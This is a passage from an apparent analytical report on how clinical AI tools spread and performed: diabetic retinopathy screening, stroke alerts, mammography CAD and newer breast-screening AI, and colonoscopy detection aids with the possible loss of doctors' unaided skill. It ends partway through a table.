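The best estimate of the share of patients reached comes from a JAMA Ophthalmology study by Shah and colleagues, described in *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy* (Hutton, 2024). They searched the records of 4.96 million people with diabetes at 62 American health care organizations. They found that 3,440 patients, or by their estimate 0.09% of people with diabetes, had received an AI eye exam since the billing code took effect in 2021. The rate barely changed, from 58 per 100,000 patients in 2021 to 58.6 in 2023.

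These numbers probably understate use because they depend on a billing code that a clinic may never enter if it wants only the quality score. Even if the true share in 2023 was ten times the recorded share, it was still below 1%. The 62 organizations were also not a random sample. More than 80% of the patients who received AI exams lived in the South, so a few health systems may account for most of the total. In the private insurance claims that Wu and colleagues studied, use of the same code grew quickly over roughly the same period.

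More recent figures come from the companies and count sites rather than patients. Digital Diagnostics told KFF Health News in about 2024 that its system was in roughly 600 sites. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review, repeats a company figure of more than 1,000 clinics. One early adopter, a group of treatment clinics in Southern California, performed about 700 exams in a year. The average clinic may well do fewer, but if 1,000 clinics each did 700, they would screen 700,000 people a year, or roughly 2% of the 38 million Americans with diabetes.

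Two competitors have FDA clearance for similar products. Eyenuk's EyeArt had a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 88% in the figures Hutton quotes. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* reports on the three pivotal studies of AEYE-DS, from the Israeli company AEYE Health. Eyenuk declined to say how many American customers it has, and AEYE Health put its own number in the "low hundreds", so the slow spread is not specific to one company.

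### Eye screening in ordinary clinics

The least favorable results for IDx-DR come from a diabetes hospital in Karlsburg, Germany. In *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026) tested it on 875 inpatients in 2020 and 2021. Staff could not obtain pictures for 92 patients (10.5%), and the software rejected the pictures of another 228 (26.1%). Only 63% of patients received a diagnosis, compared with 96% in the American trial.

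The study design explains part of this difference. The researchers didn't use drops to widen patients' pupils or let staff retake pictures that the software had rejected. Of the patients whose pupils were less than 3 mm wide, only 32% had usable pictures. Patients with a result were 46 years old on average, while those with rejected pictures were 61. Small pupils and cataracts both become more common with age. Many of the patients also had advanced disease, and about 100 had already had laser treatment, which would put them outside the American authorization.

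Practice also mattered. When a medical student began taking the pictures, the software rejected 47% of them on the first day and none on the fourth. After a break of more than six months during the pandemic, it rejected 19%. A clinic that screens only a few patients a month may never develop the skill of the trial's trained operators.

When the pictures were usable, the software detected severe retinopathy with a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 91%, measured against a specialist's examination through dilated pupils. Across all grades, it matched the specialist's grade in 54% of patients, gave a more severe one in 41% and a milder one in 5%. Hunfeld and colleagues consider this overgrading reasonable for a screening test, since an unnecessary referral does less harm than a missed case. But they conclude that a physician should continue to supervise the results, which would remove much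 of the benefit of an autonomous system.

Other clinics have done better. Atta (2026), in *AI-Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care*, describes a program in which 93.6% of screenings succeeded and fewer than 2% required drops to widen the pupils. The program referred 27% of patients to a specialist. *Diabetic Retinopathy Telemedicine Outcomes With Artificial Intelligence-Based Image Analysis* describes an American primary care program that tested IDx-DR on 1,052 patients. When the first pictures failed, staff widened the patient's pupils, took new pictures and ran the software again. The share of failed exams therefore depends heavily on the clinic's procedures, and the trial's 96% is achievable only if staff have a plan for patients with small pupils.

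A correct diagnosis prevents blindness only if the patient then sees a specialist. At Stanford, 99 of 279 patients (35.5%) in a program using IDx-DR attended a follow-up appointment within three months, versus 14 of 117 (12%) in a comparison group, according to *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*. Nearly two thirds of the AI group still did not attend. David Myung, who leads the Stanford program, told KFF Health News that patients are more likely to act on a result they hear immediately. The study was not randomized, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

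In *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care*, Leong, Wolf and colleagues (2026) also found an association between AI screening and more eye care visits by at-risk patients, among 3,745 adults referred from Johns Hopkins clinics. Abramoff was also a coauthor of this study. The clinics referred patients when the result was positive or when the software could not produce a result. This is safe, but each failed picture then uses a specialist appointment that the exam was meant to save.

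The strongest evidence that AI gets more people examined comes from young patients. In the randomized ACCESS trial, researchers either told patients to see an eye doctor or gave them an AI exam on the spot, with a result in ten minutes. Glance (2025) reports large improvements in screening and follow-up. *Report of the 2023 Mary Tyler Moore Vision Initiative Workshop* reports that AI exams raised the screening rate from 49% to 95% in a pediatric setting.

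Autonomous screening also carries a risk that these studies don't measure. The software checks only for diabetic retinopathy, so it could miss other serious conditions that a specialist might notice, such as a melanoma inside the eye. Since nobody has to look at the pictures after a negative result, a clinic may not learn of a missed case until the patient's next exam or their sight gets worse.

### How the stroke alert works

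Many strokes happen when a clot blocks an artery that supplies the brain. If the artery is large, a specialist can often remove the clot with a thin tube passed through the blood vessels. Brain tissue dies while the artery is blocked, so faster treatment can save more of it. Many hospitals can't perform the procedure, so they have to recognize the blockage and transfer the patient to one that can.

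Doctors look for these blockages with CT angiography, a scan that uses injected dye to show the blood vessels. Normally, a radiologist reads the scan and contacts the stroke team. Viz.ai's software, which the FDA authorized under the name ContaCT, analyzes the scan at the same time as the radiologist. When it detects a suspected blockage in a large artery, it sends an alert and a compressed preview of the images to a specialist's phone. The specialist then views the full images on a workstation and decides what to do. The radiologist still reads the scan as usual, because the software does not mark the images or change the order of the reading list.

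The FDA restricted the software to notifying specialists and warned against relying on it alone to make or confirm a diagnosis. If the software misses a blockage, the radiologist can therefore still find it when reading the scan. The patient loses the time an alert would have saved but, unlike a patient whose eye disease is missed, still has a doctor looking at the images that day. This protection would weaken if staff began to treat the absence of an alert as reassurance.

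For the authorization, the company tested the software on 300 stored scans, half of them with a blockage. Innolitics' *DEN170073*, a summary of the FDA file, gives a sensitivity of 87.8% and a specificity of 89.6%. In a separate analysis of 44 patients whose blockages the software had correctly detected, the alert went out an average of 7.3 minutes after the scan. Under standard care, notifying the specialist took 58.7 minutes.

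Neither test shows how often alerts are right in a hospital, where far fewer than half of scans show a large blockage. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 scanned patients have one. With the accuracy from the company's test, the software would send 88 correct alerts, interrupt specialists with 94 false ones, and miss 12 blockages. The 51-minute advantage would apply only to the 88 correct alerts, because the timing comparison left out missed blockages.

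### Payment and spread of the stroke alert

Medicare began paying for the stroke alert in October 2020, the start of its 2021 fiscal year, through a new technology add-on payment. This payment supplements the fixed amount Medicare pays for a hospital stay, and a costly new product can receive it for its first two or three years on the market. The stroke alert was the first AI software to receive one.

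The application raised questions that were new to Medicare. A product must work in a new way to qualify, and officials were unsure whether an algorithm could count as a new mechanism. They also had to estimate the software's cost per patient, which was difficult because hospitals buy it by subscription and the cost per patient falls with use. Medicare accepted the company's case under the ordinary criteria, which include a substantial clinical improvement over existing care.

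In fiscal year 2022, Medicare paid $72.4 million in supplements for the 98,000 uses mentioned in the previous section, according to MedPAC. That averages about $740 per use, or 16 times the national rate for an AI eye exam. But Medicare pays a supplement only when a patient's care costs more than the fixed payment, so hospitals received nothing for many uses. The supplement had expired by fiscal year 2024, and hospitals now have to cover the software from the fixed payment.

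Recorded use of the alert rose quickly once Medicare was paying for it. AuntMinnie's *Reimbursement drives adoption of AI software for stroke* reports on data from Vizient, a company that buys supplies for hospitals. In the last quarter of 2020, 63 of its member hospitals used the procedure code for AI stroke detection, and 130 did in the second quarter of 2021. Despite the article's title, this doesn't establish that payment caused the increase, because the first count comes from the quarter in which payment began and there is no earlier count for comparison. Payment also gave hospitals that already had the software a reason to record the code.

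The company's own counts cover a longer period:

| When | Hospitals using Viz.ai's platform (company figures) |
|---|---|
| About 2022 | More than 1,000 |
| January 2024 | More than 1,500 |
| January 2026 | Nearly 2,000 |
| July 2026 | 2,000 |

The first figure comes from AuntMinnie's *Viz.ai raises $100M in funding* and the others from the company releases *Viz.ai Adoption Surpasses 1,500 Hospitals Nationwide* (2024), *Viz.ai Closes 2025 with Record Scale and Patient Impact* (2026) and *A Decade of Increasing Access to Life Saving Treatments* (2026). All the figures count hospitals that use any part of the platform. By July 2026 the company offered more than 50 products for conditions including heart disease and cancer, so some of the 2,000 hospitals may not use the stroke alert. The company's early growth is easier to attribute to stroke because it had few other products then.

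### Treatment times and outcomes in stroke

Hospitals usually evaluate the stroke alert by comparing treatment times before and after they install it. In a recent comparison at Adventist Health and Rideout, a California hospital that transfers patients with large blockages elsewhere, the time between a patient's arrival and departure fell from 202 minutes to 113, according to AuntMinnie's *Viz.ai highlights study results presented at ISC 2026*. The time from the end of the scan to detection of the blockage fell by 84%.

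An 89-minute reduction would matter a great deal to a patient with a blocked artery. But the hospital also introduced a standard transfer procedure and partnered with a larger stroke center, and either change could have shortened the wait without any AI. The software most directly affects the time to detection. Much of the remaining time is spent arranging an ambulance and a bed at the other hospital, and an alert helps with that only by letting staff start earlier. To separate the effects, researchers would need hospitals that adopted the new procedures without the software, or a trial that assigned hospitals to start using the software at different times.

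The evidence that the alerts improve patient outcomes is less direct. Viz.ai's *A Decade of Increasing Access to Life Saving Treatments* claims a 23% reduction in disability after stroke and cites a 2021 study of patients whom hospitals had transferred for treatment. The company chose which results to highlight, and the study leaves out patients whose blockage nobody recognized in time to transfer them. Faster treatment is likely to help patients, given how stroke damages the brain, but this evidence doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the software.

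A hospital can calculate the share of correct stroke alerts by checking each one against the radiologist's report. To find the sensitivity, or the share of blockages the software detects, it also has to review the scans that produced no alert and count the blockages the software missed. Before-and-after comparisons of treatment times can't provide either number. The concerns about false alarms in the survey by Wintermark and colleagues are a good reason to measure both.

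### Why the stroke alert spread faster

The comparison between the two devices is imprecise because the figures measure different things. Viz.ai has only about twice as many sites, and there is no figure for the share of suspected stroke patients whose scans are analyzed to compare with the 0.09% for eye exams. But the stroke alert was used 98,000 times in one year in traditional Medicare, while 62 health care organizations with millions of diabetic patients recorded 3,440 people with AI eye exams in three years. The stroke alert probably reached its market sooner.

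Abramoff and colleagues argue that adoption depends mainly on payment. They point out that claims for AI eye exams began to climb immediately after Medicare introduced a national payment, and the Vizient data show a similar pattern for stroke. A higher payment could explain why the stroke alert did better and why hospitals signed subscriptions in 2020 and 2021, when they could expect hundreds of dollars for some patients.

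But payment can't fully explain adoption. In Hutton's account, the rate of AI eye exams stayed flat for two years after the billing code took effect. Viz.ai's reported hospital count rose by about 500 between January 2024 and July 2026, after the stroke supplement had ended. The supplement may have persuaded hospitals to try the software, but they apparently had other reasons to keep it, possibly including the company's newer products.

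Equipment is a more obvious difference. A hospital that treats strokes already has a CT scanner, while most primary care clinics have to buy or rent a retinal camera. Even a clinic with a camera may not be able to use it with the AI software, because the FDA authorizes the software for particular camera models. But the lack of cameras can't fully explain the flat rate of AI exams. Clinics can also photograph the retina and send the pictures to a human reader, and use of this older service rose by 185% between 2021 and 2023 in the same records. The total was still small, at a few thousand patients, but the clinics that offered the service had cameras and staff who could use them, and they still chose human readers. One reason may be that large health systems often employ eye specialists who can read the pictures.

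The stroke alert also adds less work than the eye exam. The patient needs the scan anyway, the software runs without anyone starting it, and the radiologist's routine stays the same. An AI eye exam adds a step to a primary care visit. Someone has to take four good pictures, which took the German student almost four minutes per patient at first and a little over two with practice. The clinic also has to explain the result and arrange an appointment. At Stanford, getting the system through the hospital's security and computer checks took about a year, and Myung said staff then had to learn to take pictures the software could read. The stroke alert needs installation too, and the California hospital changed its transfer procedures to benefit from it, but clinicians have less to do for each patient.

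Liability does not seem to have held IDx-DR back. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, Digital Diagnostics accepts contractual liability for the software's diagnoses, an unusual arrangement that protects the clinicians who use it. With the stroke alert, doctors remain responsible for the diagnosis. If fear of lawsuits had determined the speed of adoption, IDx-DR should have spread faster than the stroke alert. A clinic could still worry about patients who test positive and never see a specialist, since the contract may not cover what happens after the diagnosis.

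The remaining explanation is that the organization buying an AI eye exam often isn't the one that benefits most. The program that Atta describes cut the cost per diagnosed case by about 52%, but most of the saving came from lower indirect costs for patients and their caregivers, such as time and travel, so the clinic that bought the system didn't receive it. Preventing blindness also saves insurers money years later, when the patient may have a different insurer. A health system that employs both primary care doctors and eye specialists has a stronger incentive to buy, because it gains the referrals. A manager at Nebraska Medicine, which uses EyeArt, told KFF Health News that this "helps the camera pay for itself". A stroke center benefits within hours, when it treats the patient the alert identified, and its doctors can see the difference.

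Britain already has national programs that photograph the eyes of people with diabetes, so neither a shortage of cameras nor American billing rates can explain slow adoption there. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* reports that national programs have not widely integrated automated grading software, apart from Scotland's, which adopted automated triage in 2011. The UK National Screening Committee's *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026) shows that reviewers were still assessing the software against the program's criteria in March 2026. Where trained people already read the pictures, the software has to replace a service that works, and a single decision can delay it across the country.

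The evidence suggests that the two devices spread at different rates mainly because they differed in how well they fit existing work and in who benefited from them. Payment probably sped up adoption of both, and the cost of cameras slowed eye screening in small clinics. Two devices are too few to measure how much each factor contributed. Better evidence before authorization was not enough to produce faster adoption, since the eye screening device, which had a prospective trial, spread more slowly than the stroke device, which was tested on stored scans.

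### The four dates

| | IDx-DR (LumineticsCore) | Viz.ai stroke alert |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization | April 2018 | February 2018 |
| Wide use | Not reached by 2023 | About 2022 |
| Evidence from outside the maker | By 2021 | By 2021 |
| Action on that evidence | Local changes only; no clear date | No clear date |

The outside evidence on IDx-DR includes Grzybowski and Brona's 2021 pilot comparison with a rival product, which Hunfeld and colleagues cite. Few patients were receiving AI exams at the time, so clinics that bought the system later could take the comparison into account. The American Diabetes Association and the National Committee for Quality Assurance had already acted in 2020, when the main evidence was the maker's own trial. Some clinics have since dealt with failed images by dilating patients' pupils, but each made that change on its own.

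For the stroke alert, 2021 is the date of the study of transferred patients that Viz.ai cites, and it is unclear how independent that study was. By then, Medicare had been paying a supplement for the software for several months, and hospitals were adopting it quickly. The supplement later ended because such payments last only two or three years, not because anyone had found a problem with the alert.

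## Detection aids in cancer screening: mammography and colonoscopy

The FDA approved the first software for marking possible cancers on mammograms in 1998, twenty years before it authorized IDx-DR and the stroke alert. Within about a decade, American radiologists were using such software on most screening mammograms, and Medicare was paying extra for it. Large studies of ordinary practice found that it did not help radiologists detect more cancers, but its use kept growing. Newer AI has performed better in European breast screening. In colonoscopy trials, similar software helps doctors find more growths, but a Polish study suggests that doctors who get used to it may find fewer when they work without it.

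### Computer-aided detection from 1998

A screening mammogram is a breast X-ray of a woman who has no symptoms. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks places on the image that might show cancer, such as a mass or a cluster of tiny calcium deposits. The radiologist looks at each mark and decides whether to recall the woman for more tests.

The first computer-aided detection (CAD) product for mammography, ImageChecker from R2 Technology, reached the market through premarket approval, the FDA's strictest route. The early evidence came mainly from mammograms that researchers had selected. In 2000, Congress passed a law requiring Medicare to pay extra when a radiologist used CAD. According to CMS (2016), the federal agency that runs Medicare, the requirement covered only mammograms taken between April and December 2001, but the agency kept the rates afterward. AuntMinnie's *U.S. increases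 CAD reimbursement* (2003) reports an extra fee of $19.13 per exam from March 2003.

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that radiologists used computer-aided detection (CAD) on fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms in 2001, three years after its approval. By 2008, they used it on 74% of screening mammograms in Medicare. Unlike for HeartFlow and the stroke alert, usage figures for CAD exist from before payment could have had much effect, so the increase is strong evidence that payment mattered. But clinics were also replacing film with digital mammography in these years, which made CAD easier to use because staff no longer had to scan each film into a computer.

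### Accuracy in ordinary practice

Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, led a study of CAD in everyday use that appeared in the New England Journal of Medicine in April 2007. His team examined 429,345 mammograms taken between 1998 and 2002 at 43 facilities in Washington State, New Hampshire and Colorado. Seven of the facilities began using CAD during that time, so the team could compare their results before and after the change, and with results from the 36 facilities that never adopted it.

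After the seven facilities installed CAD, their radiologists recalled 13.2% of women, up from 10.1%, and the biopsy rate rose by about a fifth. The number of cancers they found barely changed. Fenton's team estimated that CAD led to about 157 extra recalls and 15 extra biopsies for each additional cancer detected.

The study was too small to determine whether CAD improved sensitivity. Only 156 women screened with CAD had cancer, and the team calculated that a firm answer would require about 750,000 mammograms. The radiologists were also new to the software, and all seven facilities used the same product.

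Lehman and colleagues compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with computer-aided detection (CAD) and 129,807 read without it, from 66 facilities between 2003 and 2009. The Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a federally funded network, supplied the data. It links mammogram records to cancer registries, so the researchers could identify cancers that the radiologists had missed.

| | Fenton: before CAD | Fenton: after CAD | Lehman: without CAD | Lehman: with CAD |
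|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 exams | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

In the larger study, radiologists performed no better with CAD on any main measure. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference, so inexperience does not explain the result. The study did not find the extra false alarms seen in Fenton's data, perhaps because the software had improved or because radiologists had learned to dismiss most of its marks.

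Neither study assigned women to CAD at random, and some other researchers reached more favorable conclusions. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* reports on a 2008 study by Gromet's group, which found that CAD raised a single reader's sensitivity with only a small increase in recalls. A randomized British trial, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), tested whether CAD could replace one of the two people who normally read each mammogram there. Among 31,057 women, one reader with CAD found about as many cancers as two readers did. Two readers generally find more than one, so the trial implies that CAD can help a single reader under some conditions. The American studies found no gain from CAD in radiologists' usual work.

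### Why correct marks did not help

In early tests, the software often marked the cancers on selected mammograms. But a correct mark helps only if the radiologist had overlooked the cancer and then takes the mark seriously. Lehman and colleagues consider the most optimistic estimate, that CAD raises sensitivity by 20%. Without CAD, a radiologist finds four or five cancers per 1,000 women, so CAD would add about one. To find it, the radiologist would have to review and reject 2,000 to 4,000 false marks.

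At that rate, a radiologist who reads 2,000 screening mammograms a year would see two useful marks among 4,000 to 8,000 false ones. Recalling every patient with a mark would mean recalling nearly everyone. Radiologists therefore have to dismiss almost all the marks, and a mark on an overlooked cancer can look much like the others.

CAD may also have made some radiologists less likely to act on findings it did not mark. Lehman and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which radiologists were less likely to call a visible mass abnormal when the software had not marked it. Similarly, in their own data, among 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. They advise caution about this result because it comes from a subgroup, and the radiologists may have seen different kinds of patients at the sites that had CAD.

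The cancers that CAD helped find were often ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. It frequently shows up as calcium deposits, which the software was good at marking. Radiologists in the Lehman study found 1.2 such cases per 1,000 women with CAD and 0.9 without it, but CAD did not increase the number of invasive cancers they found. Some of these early cases would have become dangerous and others would never have caused harm, so the benefit of finding more of them is uncertain.

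### Payment and regulation after the studies

By 2015, CAD cost Americans more than $400 million a year, according to Lehman and colleagues. Medicare paid about $7 per exam for it, and many private insurers paid more than $20. Fenton called for Medicare to stop covering CAD, Imaging Technology News (2015) reported.

Medicare ended separate billing for CAD in 2017 because the American Medical Association had merged the codes for mammography and CAD, not because of the evidence against CAD. AMA CPT Assistant's *Reporting Mammography Services* (2016) explains that CAD had become a typical part of the exam. CMS set the value of the doctor's work under the new codes by adding the old values for mammography and CAD, but the total fee for a screening exam fell, according to AuntMinnie's *How will 2017 coding changes affect radiology?* The main effect was that clinics received the same Medicare fee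 whether or not they used CAD.

Clinics kept the software in the meantime. Keen and colleagues, who had expected a decline, found CAD at 91.4% of digital mammography facilities in 2008 and 92.3% in 2016, according to Radiology Business. They suggest that radiologists valued CAD for finding calcium deposits, and that some did not know about the consortium's studies or did not accept them.

In 2020 the FDA moved CAD for mammograms from premarket approval to the less demanding 510(k) route. One commenter had asked it to make companies collect data on how the software performed after sale. The FDA refused in *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020), partly because it had received no adverse event reports about these devices in ten years. The lack of reports is weak evidence that the devices worked, because when a radiologist misses a cancer that CAD also failed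 to mark, it looks like an ordinary missed cancer, and nobody has an obvious reason to report the software. No single exam could have shown that CAD did not help, and the evidence came from comparing hundreds of thousands of them.

The order usefully requires makers to now show that their software improves readers' performance in testing, so a good score for the software alone is not enough. But readers in a test know that researchers are measuring their results, and they may treat the software's marks differently from how a radiologist with a full day's list would.

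### Newer AI in Sweden and Germany

Older CAD relied largely on features engineers chose. Newer products use deep learning, which finds useful patterns in large collections of mammograms. Many score the whole exam as well as marking suspicious spots. The best evidence for them comes from MASAI, a randomized trial in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. According to Lund University, the software marked suspicious findings and gave each exam a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The product was ScreenPoint Medical's Transpara, according to Femtech Insider. Public bodies and a cancer charity funded the trial.

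Early results showed that the AI group required 44% less reading work and that radiologists found 29% more cancers, according to ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). Finding more cancers does not necessarily benefit women, because some may be harmless. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) therefore also counted interval cancers, those diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. These include cancers that the radiologists missed and fast-growing ones that appeared later.

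The trial randomized 105,934 women. HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group with two readers, or about 82 cases against 93. A difference this small could be due to chance. The researchers designed the trial to test whether AI-supported screening was worse than two readers by more than a set margin, and it was not. ecancer and several other outlets described the result as a 12% reduction, which is a stronger claim than the data support. The reported 27% fall in more aggressive interval cancers is based on even fewer cases.

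Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% with two readers, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups, according to Epocrates. These figures imply that radiologists detected roughly 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers followed. Most of the additional cancers probably would not have caused symptoms within two years. Radiologists might have found many of them at the next screening, and treating those earlier could help. Others might never have caused harm, but detecting them would still raise the measured sensitivity. Later screening rounds should help distinguish between these two types of cancer.

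Even so, one radiologist with AI replaced two on most exams without an increase in missed cancers or false alarms. The British trial had tested a similar substitution with older CAD, but the newer software also increased the number of cancers found.

PRAIM, a German study published in Nature Medicine in 2025, included 463,094 women at 12 screening sites. Radiologists chose whether to use AI software from Vara. The software labeled exams that looked clearly normal and raised an alert if a radiologist had judged an exam normal that the software rated as highly suspicious. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the other group, and they recalled nearly the same share of women in both.

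These alerts appeared on only about 1.5% of exams in the AI group, compared with two to four false marks per exam with old CAD, so radiologists could take each alert seriously. But because radiologists chose when to use the AI, the two groups of exams may have differed in ways that the statistical adjustments did not remove. The published results also don't include interval cancers.

### Whether the results apply in the United States

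American clinics usually have one radiologist read each mammogram. Gromet told AuntMinnie in 2008 that cost and staffing made a second reader impractical for most of them. Much of the benefit in MASAI came from dropping the second reader, which a clinic with one reader can't do. Such a clinic would be adding AI to a single radiologist's reading, as it did with CAD. MASAI didn't test that change, because it had no group in which one radiologist read every exam without AI.

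American radiologists also recall many more women. In the Swedish trial, 15 of every 1,000 women without cancer had a false alarm (98.5% specificity), compared with 84 of every 1,000 at the specificity Lehman and colleagues measured with CAD (91.6%). AI might be more useful in the United States for reducing false alarms than for finding more cancers, but the Swedish trial had too few false alarms to show how large that reduction would be. American women also tend to have mammograms more often. About 70% of the exams in the Lehman study took place roughly a year after the previous one, so a cancer missed at one exam has less time to grow before the next.

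The FDA's 2020 order covers software that directs a radiologist's attention to parts of an image, but excludes software for triage. An American clinic might therefore buy a product to mark images and never use its scores to decide how many people read an exam. The MASAI trial tested only Transpara. The trial's results are encouraging for similar products, but another company's software could have a different false alarm rate or miss different cancers.

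The European studies are good evidence that current software detects cancers better than CAD did, and that it can replace a second reader in an organized screening program. How much it helps an American radiologist reading alone remains uncertain.

### What American breast radiologists report

A survey of 215 members of the Society of Breast Imaging, by Azadeh Elmi of the University of California, San Diego, and her colleagues, gives some indication of AI use in American clinics. AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice* describes the results, which appeared in August 2026. About 47% of respondents had adopted AI for detecting breast cancer, and another 11% planned to. The researchers asked users what had changed and the others what they expected.

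| | Users who reported it | Non-users who expected it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer women recalled | 34.7% | 59.3% |
| Fewer biopsies | 9.1% | 36.4% |
| Less burnout | 29.4% | 56.0% |

The two groups had similar views about the effect on patient outcomes, but the table suggests that radiologists considering AI expect more from it than current users report. It doesn't show that the users were disappointed, because it compares different people. The users may have expected less from the start, or worked at clinics whose recall rates were already low.

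*Assessing Artificial Intelligence in Breast Imaging* (Nenow, Abdelrahman and colleagues, February 2026) reports more favorable results from an earlier survey of the same society, sent out in May 2024. It found that 55.6% of respondents used AI-based detection. Among those who answered a question about benefits, 71% named better efficiency, 65% higher cancer detection and 39% fewer recalls. Respondents saw the most false alarms on surgical scars and harmless calcium deposits, which radiologists can often recognize from earlier exams and the patient's history.

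Only 162 of 2,264 members (7.2%) responded to that survey, so its figure for use may be too high. The lower figure in the more recent survey doesn't show that use fell, because the samples and questions differed. Neither survey measured how many cancers radiologists found. A radiologist can't easily tell from experience whether the software helps find more cancers, since one extra cancer per 1,000 women would mean about two a year for someone who reads 2,000 exams a year. Clinics would need to compare their results before and after installing the software.

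### AI in colonoscopy

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible camera through the colon to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The doctor removes any they find, so the exam can prevent cancer as well as find it. AI software analyzes the video as the camera moves and draws a box around anything that might be a growth. The FDA authorized the first such system, GI Genius, in April 2021 through the De Novo route.

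The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* notes that many trials have shown higher detection with AI. In 2024, Soleymanjahi and colleagues combined 44 randomized trials covering about 36,000 patients and found a detection rate of 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without it.

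Results from routine care have been less consistent. At Stanford, Uri Ladabaum's team made the software available for colonoscopies without asking the doctors to change anything else. They reported in 2023 that the detection rate was about 40%, compared with 42% beforehand. One center's result doesn't outweigh dozens of randomized trials, but it shows that installing the software does not always raise the detection rate.

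Doctors' behavior in trials may explain some of the difference. They can see whether the AI is on, and they know that researchers are counting what they find, so they may search more carefully and check every box the software draws. The software also depends on the doctor's technique, because it can mark only what appears on the video. An adenoma behind a fold of the colon stays hidden unless the doctor moves the camera to expose it. A doctor who relies on the boxes and withdraws the camera faster could lose some of the benefit.

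The number of extra growths found is also an indirect measure of benefit, because it does not show how many cancers their removal prevented. Many small adenomas never become cancer, and removing them still adds cost and a small risk of bleeding.

### Working without AI after getting used to it

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied whether routine use of AI changed doctors' unaided detection. The data came from four Polish centers between September 2021 and March 2022, according to Ynet's *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*. The centers introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it for only some colonoscopies, depending on the date of the exam, so Budzyń and colleagues could compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction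 and the three months after. All 19 doctors were experienced.

The adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648). If the difference is real, doctors would miss adenomas in about 60 more patients per 1,000 colonoscopies. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the decline could be anywhere from slight to severe. It remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex.

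Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him, and he suggested that doctors had come to rely too much on the AI. A doctor who expects the AI to draw a box around every growth may search less actively, and may keep doing so when the AI is off. In a letter to the journal, Levartovsky and Kopylov discussed the finding in light of research on automation bias, the tendency to rely on a computer's judgment instead of one's own.

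Other changes at the centers could also explain the fall. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Colonoscopies rose from 795 in the period before AI was introduced to 1,382 in the period after, counting those with and without AI, so doctors may have been more tired or rushed.

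A further reason for doubt is that, after the centers introduced AI, the detection rate in AI-assisted colonoscopies was about 25%, below the 28.4% that doctors had previously achieved without it. Trials suggest that the software should have raised the rate, so either the doctors' own searching had declined enough to cancel out its help, or the patients or working conditions had changed in a way that lowered detection generally. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. A change in attention seems more likely than a lasting loss of ability, and it might be easier to reverse.

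Okumura and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, presents their findings as a sign that doctors learn from long-term use of the software. Both conclusions could be correct, because a doctor might learn to find more adenomas with AI and still find fewer without it than before. A study of skill loss therefore has to include exams with the AI switched off. The most useful design would follow the same doctors for several years and compare them with doctors at centers that never installed AI. Until someone does this, the Polish result should be treated as a plausible warning from one study rather than an established effect.

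### How performance can change when the software does not

With detection aids, the patient's result depends on both the doctor and the software. A fixed program always marks the same image the same way, but over the years the doctor may learn to ignore the marks, start to treat unmarked areas as safe, or search less carefully. Their joint performance can then fall even if the patients and scanners have not changed. A hospital would not detect this decline by rerunning the software on stored test images.

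A hospital has to track what its doctors find to notice such a change, and mammography has better data for this than most other areas where AI is used. An equipment list in the CMS rule for 2017 describes a database that facilities need for their federally required quality audit, covering recalls, missed cancers and detection rates. Similar records, combined with cancer registries, made the Fenton and Lehman studies possible.

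Even careful tracking can miss a loss of skill if it combines exams with and without AI. Suppose a doctor's detection rate in colonoscopy was 30% before AI was introduced. Afterward, the rate is 33% in exams with AI but 24% in exams without it. If the doctor uses AI for nine exams in ten, the overall rate is about 32%, which looks like an improvement. The loss affects patients only when the system is down or the doctor works somewhere that doesn't have it. A hospital could detect the loss by switching the AI off for a small, random share of exams, but it would have to justify withholding a tool it believes helps patients.

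If a hospital always has AI available, better overall detection may outweigh the loss of unaided skill. The loss is more serious if the software is poor at recognizing a particular kind of growth or cancer, because a doctor who would once have caught it may no longer be looking as closely.

### The four dates

| | CAD for mammograms | Newer AI for mammograms | AI for colonoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|
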